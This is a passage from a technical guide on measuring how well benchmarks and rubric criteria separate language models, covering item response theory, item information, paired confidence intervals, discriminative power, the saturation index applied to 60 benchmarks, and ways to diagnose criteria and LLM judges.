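An item-rest correlation describes a criterion and a panel together. Item response theory tries to pull the two apart by giving every model an ability, written θ, and every criterion a curve that relates ability to the chance of passing. In the two-parameter model, the chance is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. A high *b* means a hard criterion, unlike a high pass rate. The discrimination, *a*, controls how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. With *a* = 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 82% of the time and a model one unit below passes 18%. With *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. With *a* = 0, every model has the same chance of passing.

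The software searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed verdicts most probable. It assumes that once a model's ability is known, its verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict its verdict on another. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the analyst must fix the scale, usually by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

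Estimation fails for a criterion that gives every model the same result. If every model passes, lowering the difficulty always fits the data slightly better, so the estimate falls towards minus infinity. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed such items before fitting. They ran 114 models on seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks to look for wrong answer keys, and dropped 1,685 of 20,986 questions because every generative model gave the same answer.

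Inverted criteria are easier to miss because many versions of the model allow only positive values of *a*, so the best fit for an inverted criterion is a nearly flat curve. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a model of this kind to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions had an estimated discrimination of exactly zero. Some of the 121 may be unrelated to ability, and others may be questions that stronger models get wrong more often. The sign of the item-rest correlation helps tell these apart, so it is worth computing even when a more elaborate analysis follows. A low correlation can also be a strong clue that the reference answer is wrong. Among the 100 questions with the lowest item-rest correlations in Land and Bikel's data, 98 had a wrong reference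 answer, according to labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after comparing the judgements of several strong models and setting aside questions with no single best answer.

Item response theory also changes how models are scored. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria that a model passes. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different abilities. A model that passes a criterion with *a* = 2 and fails one with *a* = 0.5 ranks above a model that does the reverse. This is a serious change for a rubric that assigns points by importance. A criterion worth ten points because a mistake could kill the patient would lose most of its influence if it discriminated poorly. It is therefore safer to use the discriminations to describe the criteria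 than to replace the rubric's weights with them.

### Item information

The practical advantage of the curve is that it shows where on the ability scale a criterion is useful. Item information measures how much one verdict narrows the estimate of a model's ability. It compares how fast the chance of passing changes with ability to how noisy a single verdict is. The slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), and the variance of one verdict is *P*(1 − *P*). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

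*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

In the factor *P*(1 − *P*), *P* is one model's chance of passing the criterion. The factor therefore differs from the variance of a pass/fail criterion across a panel, although the two have the same form. If a judge grades by tossing a coin, *P* is 0.5 for every model, but *a* is zero, so the information is also zero.

Two criteria can have the same discrimination (*a* = 1.5) even though one has medium difficulty (*b* = 0) and the other is very easy (*b* = −3).

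| Ability of the model, θ | Information from the criterion at *b* = 0 | Information from the criterion at *b* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.024 |
| −1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| −3 | 0.024 | 0.56 |

A model at θ = 0 passes the easy criterion 98.9% of the time, so we learn almost nothing about it from one more pass. The medium criterion is about 23 times as informative for this model. For a model at θ = −3, the easy criterion is about 23 times as informative as the medium one, because the model may or may not pass the easy criterion but nearly always fails the medium one. "Answers in English" is an example of such an easy criterion.

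Information adds up across criteria, and the standard error of a model's ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a model at θ = 0, ten criteria at *b* = 0 give a standard error of 0.42, while ten at *b* = −3 give 2.0, twice the standard deviation of ability in the whole panel. It would take about 230 criteria at *b* = −3 to match the ten at *b* = 0.

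A criterion with high discrimination gives more information than one with low discrimination near its own difficulty, but can give less further away. At θ = 0, a criterion with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 gives 2.25 units of information, against 0.25 for one with *a* = 1 and the same difficulty. At θ = 1.5, the first gives only 0.10 and the second 0.15. A criterion with very high discrimination separates models below its difficulty from models above it, but does little to separate two models that are both well above it. A rubric for comparing models over a wide range of ability therefore needs criteria of varied difficulty.

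### Discrimination in MMLU and MMLU-Pro

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports item-rest correlations for two real benchmarks. The paper argues that evaluators should publish every model's result on every question, and it builds an archive of more than 10.7 million such results. The analysis uses 567 questions from MMLU, answered by 66 models from before November 2023. It also uses 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder and more carefully reviewed successor, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. For each question, the paper correlates the models' scores with their total scores on all the other questions.

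| Pass rate of the question | MMLU questions | Mean item-rest correlation | MMLU-Pro questions | Mean item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Weighted by the number of questions, the average correlation is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. More than half of the MMLU questions (316 of 567) fall in the two hardest groups, where the average correlation is 0.14 or lower. In MMLU-Pro, only the 86 hardest questions have an average that low, and another 22 have constant scores, so their correlation is undefined. Correlations vary within each group, so these counts of weak questions are approximate, but they suggest that much of MMLU contributed little to its ranking of these models.

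The 144 hardest MMLU questions have pass rates below 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 expected from guessing blindly among four options. Most of the models chose the same wrong answers or disagreed with the key. The stronger models did no better than the weaker ones, so these questions were not useful for ranking despite their difficulty.

Easy questions in MMLU-Pro, by contrast, do help separate models. More than a third of the benchmark's questions have pass rates of at least 80%, yet their correlations still average 0.50. The panel of 72 models was broad enough to include some that failed these questions, and those models tended to be the weaker ones. Discarding every question with a pass rate above 90%, or even 80%, would have removed a good deal of useful information about the lower half of the panel.

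The paper also plots curves for three MMLU questions. For each question, it sorts the 66 models into six equal bins by their score on the remaining questions and calculates the pass rate in each bin. For question 496, which has an item-rest correlation of 0.84, the pass rate rises as the models get better. Questions 55 and 374 have correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. Such a plot takes a few minutes to make and shows patterns that the correlation doesn't, such as a curve that rises and then dips for the strongest models.

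To test whether the results depended on the choice of models, the paper expanded the MMLU-Pro panel to 122 models and drew 1,000 random samples of 72 from it. The questions' discrimination values in these samples had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original values. The order of the questions was therefore stable, although the expanded panel included the original 72 models, which makes agreement more likely. The values for individual questions were less certain, with 90% intervals about 0.23 wide on average. Even with this much data, a question at 0.25 might well be as good as one at 0.35.

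The comparison between the two tests is weaker than the results within each one, because the models that took MMLU were older and did not overlap in time with those that took MMLU-Pro. Some of the difference between the averages may therefore come from differences between the models. MMLU-Pro had the higher average in every band of pass rates, which makes it less likely that its easier questions explain the whole difference. Weak questions are also common in other benchmarks. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a form of item response theory to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and found several kinds of significant shortcomings in their measurement quality.

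### Choosing items by information

If the useful questions depend on a model's ability, each model could get its own selection. Computerised adaptive tests for people have long worked this way, moving to a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a mistake. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models under the name Fluid Benchmarking.

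They first fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six benchmarks, using the published results of 102 language models. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the procedure re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question with the most information at that estimate. It stops after a set number of questions and reports the ability estimate instead of the percentage correct.

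Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models at 61 to 94 points during training, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. They checked whether a score on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark for the same skill, and how much scores varied between consecutive checkpoints. They compared the full method with a random sample of questions, scored either by percentage correct or by estimated ability. Lower is better on both measures.

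| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, the scoring method accounted for almost all the improvement in rank error, and choosing informative questions accounted for almost all the reduction in fluctuation. With ten questions, both steps improved both measures. On MMLU, the method beat random sampling with one-fiftieth as many questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by information. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, and information depends on discrimination squared (*a*²), so the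 method rarely chose them, even though nobody had identified them first.

Reductions of this size are also possible outside general knowledge tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, predicted the models' performance from 1–3% of more than 5,000 questions.

Adaptive selection saves less work with rubric criteria than with multiple-choice questions. Skipping a question means the model doesn't have to answer it, but skipping a criterion saves only a judge call, because the model still has to write the response. Adaptive selection would also mean grading different models on different criteria, which makes it harder to explain why one model lost. A fixed selection avoids this. CalibratedRubric, a removal method described later, selects criteria by their information, and Rubric Response Theory applies the same approach to reweighting.

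Hofmann and colleagues also point out that questions none of the 102 original models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the fitted curves can't distinguish one from another. A new model that is better than all 102 quickly reaches these questions. The curves therefore need refitting as better models appear, and any discrimination figures for a rubric need recalculating too.

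### Too few models

A human test might have thousands of takers and fifty questions, whereas an evaluation of language models usually has more questions than models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Takayama and Shimizu, citing this work, name two difficulties in particular: there are few models relative to questions, and the models' abilities do not follow a normal curve.

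Takayama and Shimizu simulated between 25 and 1,000 models answering 100 questions, and found that the error in the estimated discriminations and difficulties was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, and repeated responses from the same models do not count towards that number.

A small rubric trial with twelve models and eight criteria gives only 96 pass rates. Fitting the two-parameter model to them means estimating two numbers for each criterion and one for each model, or 28 in all, less two for fixing the scale. Software will produce estimates, but a single unusual model can change them completely. The item-rest correlation and a plot of each model's pass rate are about all that a panel of this size can support. The two-parameter model becomes more reasonable with something like the 66 to 114 models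 in the studies above, although the estimates for individual questions are still rough.

Some teams could get more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the correct option on multiple-choice questions. A probability of 0.7 is more informative than a plain "correct". In one of Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to a panel of 100 with right-or-wrong results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. Free-text responses graded with a rubric have no such probability. The nearest equivalent is a model's pass rate over repeated responses, which takes more work to collect.

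### Models from the same family

A panel of 66 models may contain far fewer than 66 independent ones. Developers release several sizes of the same model, and other groups fine-tune them, so families of models share training data and behaviors. Suppose five models in a panel of twelve derive from the same strong base model and, like it, always end with a summary. The criterion "Ends with a summary" will have a high item-rest correlation, but the evidence for it comes from one base model counted five times.

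Family patterns appear in real data. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted models' estimated ability against their average probability of a correct answer for one MMLU subject, the models fell into separate curved bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models with the same average but in different bands succeeded on different questions.

Land and Bikel limited this problem by leaving out models until no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. A rubric team can do the same with its own table if it has enough verdicts to compare two models reliably. It can also recompute its results with one developer left out at a time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* did this for the 17 developers in its panel of 122 models, and even without Qwen's 27 models the discriminations correlated at 0.99 with the full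 results. That is reassuring for a large and varied panel, but in a panel of twelve, removing a family of five could reverse the sign of a correlation, so the check is worth running.

### More than one ability

The rest score and the two-parameter model both treat quality as a single scale, but models with nearly equal totals can succeed on different questions. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and describe two such models, whose totals differ by only 14 questions. Their method places models and questions on a map where distances show which models do unexpectedly well on which questions. Questions close together on the map often shared the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", so some of the differences between models apparently came from a preference for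 particular answers.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found the same kind of problem in a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal someone is afraid of. The puzzles formed three clusters that corresponded to their correct answers. The answer was always "sheep" in one cluster, almost always "wolf" in another, and mostly "mouse" or "cat" in the third. A puzzle in this set could have high discrimination because a model tends to answer "wolf".

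The assumption of a single ability fails worse for some subjects than for others. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU analysis, a single dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in high-school psychology but only 21% in high-school mathematics. These checks are exploratory, but they suggest that one ability scale summarizes psychology reasonably well and mathematics poorly.

Rubrics are especially prone to this because they are designed to combine different qualities. For example, a rubric might have nine criteria on medical content and one that requires an answer of under 150 words. If the models with the best content write long answers, the length criterion will come out inverted, even though it may measure brevity perfectly well. Where a rubric has groups of criteria for accuracy, safety and style, it is fairer to compare each criterion with the others in its own group, though the rest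 score is then noisier because it includes fewer criteria.

The statistical alternative is to model several abilities, but estimating them takes more data. Hofmann and colleagues tried this for Fluid Benchmarking and got worse results than with one ability for each benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the two approaches predicted scores about equally well from 16 calibration questions, but with 128 questions, the version with several abilities had lower error on every task. A rubric with ten criteria is well below that range, so for most rubrics, the people who wrote the criteria have to group them.

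### Predicting discrimination from the wording

Testing a criterion on a whole panel of models takes time and money. A language model that could estimate the criterion's discrimination by reading it would save both. Two studies tested whether language models can do this on school and language exams, where the true values come from human students.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 42 language models could predict the discrimination of 793 reading-comprehension questions from Cambridge English exams. Each model saw the passage, question, options and correct answer, and gave its prediction as a number. It did this under four prompts, three of which told it to act as a student of low, medium or high proficiency. Within each exam level, the median correlation between the predictions and the true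 values was 0.012, which is practically zero. The best of the 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.172, but this overstates how well the method works because it is the highest of so many attempts. Showing the models four or eight solved examples helped them predict values in the usual range but did not reliably help them rank the questions.

Having the models answer the questions worked better than asking for a prediction. Chen and colleagues treated the 42 models as students and computed item-rest correlations from their answers. These correlated at 0.231 with the values from human students. A team that used them to select a fifth of the questions for review would find 41% of those that discriminated poorly among students. That could help the team decide which questions to read first, but it is far from a substitute for a trial.

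Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Foundational ASSIST*. They fitted the two-parameter model to 1.7 million answers by 5,000 school students, then showed four language models pairs of maths problems. The models picked the harder problem in 64–69% of pairs. They picked the problem that better separated strong students from weak ones in only 31–47% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, and did worse on pairs with a larger difference in discrimination. Results this far below chance suggest a consistent mistake, and Worden and colleagues suspect that the models picked the harder problem as the more discriminating one. In this dataset, very hard problems often separated students poorly, much like the hardest questions in MMLU.

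Both studies concern differences between students, and neither asked a language model which rubric criteria would separate other language models. That task might be easier, since a model may be better at predicting the typical failures of language models than those of fourteen-year-olds. Today's best models might also do better than the four in the maths study, which were open models well behind them. But the 0.231 result shows that even real answers from one population poorly predict discrimination in another, and language models change much faster than students do.

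There is also less reason to rely on prediction here than in education, where an exam board has to recruit hundreds of students to try out a new question and risks leaking it. A rubric team can collect responses from a dozen models in an afternoon and reuse them whenever it rewrites a criterion, so each new version needs only another round of judging.

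## Measuring whether the whole rubric or benchmark still separates models

A rubric can consist entirely of criteria with high discrimination and still leave many models tied. Suppose six of twelve models pass all ten criteria in a rubric and the other six fail all ten. Every criterion then has an item-rest correlation of 1, but 30 of the 66 pairs of models are tied. The spread (the difference between the highest and lowest total) is also as large as it can be, so a large spread does not mean that a rubric separates models well.

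Suppose instead that the rubric has eleven criteria of different difficulty. Only the best model passes the hardest one, the best two pass the next, and so on down to the easiest, which only the weakest model fails. The totals run from 11 to 0 with no ties, even though the easiest and hardest criteria have item-rest correlations of only 0.42.

Good criteria can also cancel each other out. If models A and B pass three criteria on accuracy and fail three on brevity, while C and D do the reverse, all four models score 3, even though the criteria within each group give identical results.

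These examples also assume that the models would get the same results on new prompts. In practice, totals vary with the choice of prompts, so a gap between two totals is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than this variation would produce.

### Confidence intervals on paired differences

Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts, and each answer is graded pass or fail. Model A passes 80 and model B passes 70. Calculated separately, the 95% confidence intervals for their pass rates are about 72–88% for A and 61–79% for B. The intervals overlap, so the models look hard to tell apart.

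Separate intervals ignore the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Suppose both models pass 66 of them and both fail 16. On the remaining 18, A alone passes 14 and B alone passes 4. Some prompts are hard for everyone, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that source of variation. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each prompt, subtract B's score from A's. Here the differences are 1 on 14 prompts, −1 on 4 prompts and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 0.10.
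2. Divide the standard deviation of the differences (0.41) by the square root of the number of prompts (10). This gives a standard error of 0.041.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. The interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points.

The interval excludes zero, so A is probably better than B on prompts of this kind. If the models had been tested on separate sets of prompts and had the same pass rates, the interval would have been −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. The difference is also significant under McNemar's test (*p* = 0.03), which uses only the 18 prompts where the models got different results.

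The same steps work for a rubric with many criteria, using each response's share of the available points instead of a pass or fail. A team that collects several responses to each prompt should average their scores first. When the scores have an awkward distribution, the bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. It draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

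The sample size in these calculations is the number of prompts, because verdicts on the same response are related. For HealthBench, this is the number of conversations, not the much larger number of criteria. The margins of error that Cuadron and Gupta (2026) list for several coding benchmarks in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* show how much this matters. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 separate tasks, has a margin of ±4.4 percentage points. SWE-Milestone grades 98 code changes, which would give a margin of about ±10 points if they were independent, but they come from only seven long tasks, and the margin is ±29.8 points.

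None of these intervals account for a judge's steady preference for certain models, which extra prompts do not remove.

### The share of model pairs that differ significantly

A team can test a whole panel of models by comparing every pair and reporting the share that differ significantly. Researchers who study search engines call this share *discriminative power*. Tetsuya Sakai introduced it in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* (2006) as a way to choose between methods of scoring search results. In *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2007), Sakai took the best entry from each of 15 teams and tested all 105 pairs with 1,000 bootstrap samples of the search topics. Because the systems and topics stay the same, a scoring method that separates more pairs than another is more sensitive.

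Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, compared scoring methods on five collections of search results. The simplest method, which counts the relevant documents in the first ten results, separated 59% of pairs of search systems on average. A method that covers the first 1,000 results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top separated 70%. A rubric team can compare old and revised rubrics the same way by grading the same responses with both.

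A high share does not show that the scores measure the right thing. Webber and colleagues point out that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative. A team should not aim for 100% either, since some models in the panel may really be equal.

Arena-Hard (2024) introduced a simpler version called *separability with confidence*, the share of model pairs whose individual confidence intervals do not overlap. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark on reasoning about tables, used it to check whether combining several datasets was worthwhile. Separability was 38% on one dataset and 71% on another, but 79% on all the examples together. *EffiEval* (2025) used the measure to compare methods of choosing a smaller set of benchmark questions.

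Separability is a strict test because, for two models with equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. An ordinary test of two independent scores requires a gap of 2.8, and a paired test usually requires less. Cuadron and Gupta report intervals for ten coding agents working through chains of 20 requests, and only 14 of the 45 pairs have intervals that do not overlap. The intervals of the two best agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 61.6%, overlap.

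Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so if all the models were equal, tests at the 5% level would find about three significant differences on average. The Holm correction reduces this risk by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest, comparing the first with 0.05/66, the second with 0.05/65 and so on, and stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Another option is a test designed for all pairs at once. Sakai recommends a randomised version of Tukey's test over separate tests of each pair, on a software page at NTCIR, a Japanese project for evaluating search systems.

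The share of model pairs that a benchmark separates depends as much on the choice of models as on the choice of test. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, with up to 137 scored questions per model. Of the 378 pairs, 155 had intervals that did not overlap and 154 differed under McNemar's test with the Holm correction, so both methods separated about 41% of pairs. But neither method separated any pair among the five best models that Epstein tested through the same service, although their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%, so the 41% figure is of little use to someone choosing between those five. Webber and colleagues also found that weak systems inflate discriminative power, because almost every strong system beats them. A team should therefore report the share for the whole panel and again for the models it is choosing between.

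Checking whether a model meets a standard instead involves comparing the model's own interval with the required score. Epstein required 95%, but the best model's interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the benchmark could not show whether the model met the requirement. Epstein calculates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions to show that it fell short.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

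### The saturation index

People often call a benchmark saturated when its best models all have high scores and nobody can tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number that requires only a leaderboard and the size of the test. For scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the calculation is:

1. Take the five highest scores, from *s*₁ (the best) to *s*₅.
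2. Replace the number of test items, *n*, with an effective sample size *n*ₑ = *n*^α. The default for α is 0.5, so 1,000 items count as about 32.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth models: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ].
4. Divide the gap by the standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. Calculate the index, exp(−*R*²). It is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

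The index has five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (below 0.3), moderate (below 0.7), high (below 0.9) and very high (0.9 or more).

Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.93 on a test of 1,000 items. The result depends heavily on α:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| *R* | 0.34 | 1.88 |
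| Saturation index | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Category | high | low |

With α = 1, the standard error is the usual one for independent items. Akhtar and colleagues chose a smaller α because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated almost automatically. The smaller α makes benchmarks of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't estimate how many independent items a test contains.

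Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks in the same category. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave the same correlation, and 48.3% of benchmarks kept their category. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

The categories also don't match the usual significance threshold. An *R* of 1.96 corresponds to an index of 0.02, so a benchmark can have "low" saturation even when a standard test can't separate its first and fifth models, as in the example with α = 1.

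A rubric team with its own data can improve on the default formula, which treats the models as if they had answered different questions. Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from judges need their own estimates of uncertainty. The team can replace the standard error in step 3 with the standard error of the paired difference between the first and fifth models, which requires no choice of α.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

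Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which they chose because AI developers used them repeatedly or researchers cited them widely. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. These counts use the default α and would be lower with α = 1.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a statistical model that included all the factors. Developers have had longer to optimise their models for older tests, and the questions have had longer to leak into training data.

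The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly due to the formula, because with the default α, a test with 16 times as many items gets twice the *R* for the same scores. But larger tests also measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to use more items still holds.

Benchmarks written or curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were the most saturated in the raw figures, but they were also older, so the study can't fully separate the effect of crowdsourcing from that of age. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English-only ones, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

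Public and private benchmarks were similarly saturated, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit from hiding the test data. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, so a team can't expect a rubric to keep separating models just because it grades free text.

### Saturation and stagnation

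Models can have indistinguishable scores that are far below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*, and reserve *saturation* for cases where the best models are also approaching the benchmark's ceiling. Stagnation may end when better models arrive, but it may also come from a noisy evaluation or a faulty test.

Two of their examples have similar index values but very different scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. On LiveBench, which its developers update regularly to keep questions out of training data, the top models were within 1.1 points of each other, for an index of 0.99, but they scored only about 79%, which left plenty of room to improve. With α = 1, the index for MATH-500 drops to 0.14, while LiveBench's stays at about 0.70.

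The index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and the best model reaches that score by definition. A gap between 0.51 and 0.49 on 1,000 items has a higher index (0.98) than the gap between 0.95 and 0.93, because scores near the middle of the scale have larger standard errors. The 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation may therefore include some that have only stagnated.

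To tell the difference, someone has to look at the scores and work out the highest score realistically possible, which may be less than 100%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models can stop improving on such a benchmark well below 100% even when they have solved nearly everything it can fairly measure.

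### From floor to ceiling on ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark that is too hard for every model can become too easy for the best ones within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Those scores were too low to separate the leading models.

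By July, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort on both. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The same games could therefore show large differences between effort levels on the standard setup and almost none on the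 adapted one.

A benchmark can be at its ceiling for the best models and near its floor for others. ARC Prize's results include 19 ARC-AGI-3 scores from July to November 2026. Six are above 96%, ten are below 11%, and three fall in between. The benchmark clearly separates the top group from the bottom group, much like the ten identical criteria at the start of this section, but it has little room to separate models within the top group.

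These changes also quickly make published lists of saturated benchmarks out of date. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the expert-curated benchmarks that had remained unsaturated. By late November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's results all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a saturation index of exactly 1. On ARC-AGI-2, the top five scores were between 93.8% and 95.8%.

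## Finding out why a criterion does not separate models

A criterion can have a pass rate of 100% because every model has mastered the skill, because the judge passes responses that don't meet the criterion, or because the criterion is worded so loosely that almost any response qualifies. The scores are the same in each case, so finding the cause takes a further test.

Reading a criterion is rarely enough to find out why it does not separate models. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented spreadsheet task whose rubric looks complete until someone compares the attempts. A user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. One attempt fills the column with formulas, another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, and a third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet. All three pass the criteria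 for the column's label and its sums. No criterion covers the difference between live formulas and pasted numbers, so the first two attempts tie. The criterion "no other sheet is modified" gives unreliable verdicts because judges can disagree about whether restyling a header counts.

### From the score pattern to the cause

| Pattern | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model passes | Lenient judge | Remove the required content from good responses. The judge still passes them, even when the criterion is precise. |
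| | Vague wording | The damaged responses pass under the original wording and fail under a precise one. |
| | The criterion repeats an instruction in the prompt | Delete the instruction and collect new responses. The pass rate falls. |
| | Easy prompts | Use harder prompts that need the same skill. Some models start to fail. |
| | Mastered skill | The judge rejects damaged responses, and the models still pass on harder prompts. |
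| Every model fails | Hard task | The judge passes a correct reference answer, and an expert agrees that the prompt calls for it. |
| | Impossible task | An expert who has only the model's information can't meet the criterion either. |
| | Unrequested requirement | Add the requirement to the prompt. The pass rate rises. |
| | Strict judge | The judge fails responses that experts say meet the criterion. |
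| Weaker models pass more often | Wrong criterion or reference answer | Experts side with the stronger models. |
| | Reward for something irrelevant, such as length | Change only that feature of a response. The verdict changes. |
| Verdicts change on repetition | Ambiguous wording | Define the disputed term. The verdicts settle. |
| | Missing evidence | Show the judge what it needs to decide. The verdicts settle. |
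| | Erratic judge | Verdicts change even on clear-cut responses to a precise criterion. |

Software can find the patterns in the left-hand column, and some of the removal procedures described later automatically filter for constant, inverted and unstable criteria, but finding their causes takes more work. A faulty judge can produce any of these patterns, so it makes sense to test the judge before drawing conclusions about the models. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends that a judge and its rubric pass a test on answers with known outcomes before they grade real ones.

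A practical order is to rule out truncated and missing outputs, repeat the verdicts, test the judge, test the wording, and only then change the prompts or the models. The early steps reuse existing responses, while new prompts need new ones from the whole panel.

### Testing the judge with damaged responses

The most direct test of a judge is to damage a good response on purpose and see whether the verdict changes:

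1. Choose responses that a person has confirmed meet the criterion.
2. Make a copy of each one without the required content, leaving the rest alone. For a criterion that forbids something, add the forbidden content instead.
3. Make a control copy by removing an unrelated sentence of similar length.
4. Have the judge grade all the versions separately, without telling it which is which.

The judge should pass the originals and the controls and fail the damaged copies. The controls show how often a verdict changes for reasons unrelated to the criterion. A person should check the edits, since a stray phrase elsewhere in the response may still meet the requirement. Around 30 responses are enough to identify a bad judge, but a judge that rejects all 30 damaged copies could still have a true error rate as high as 10%.

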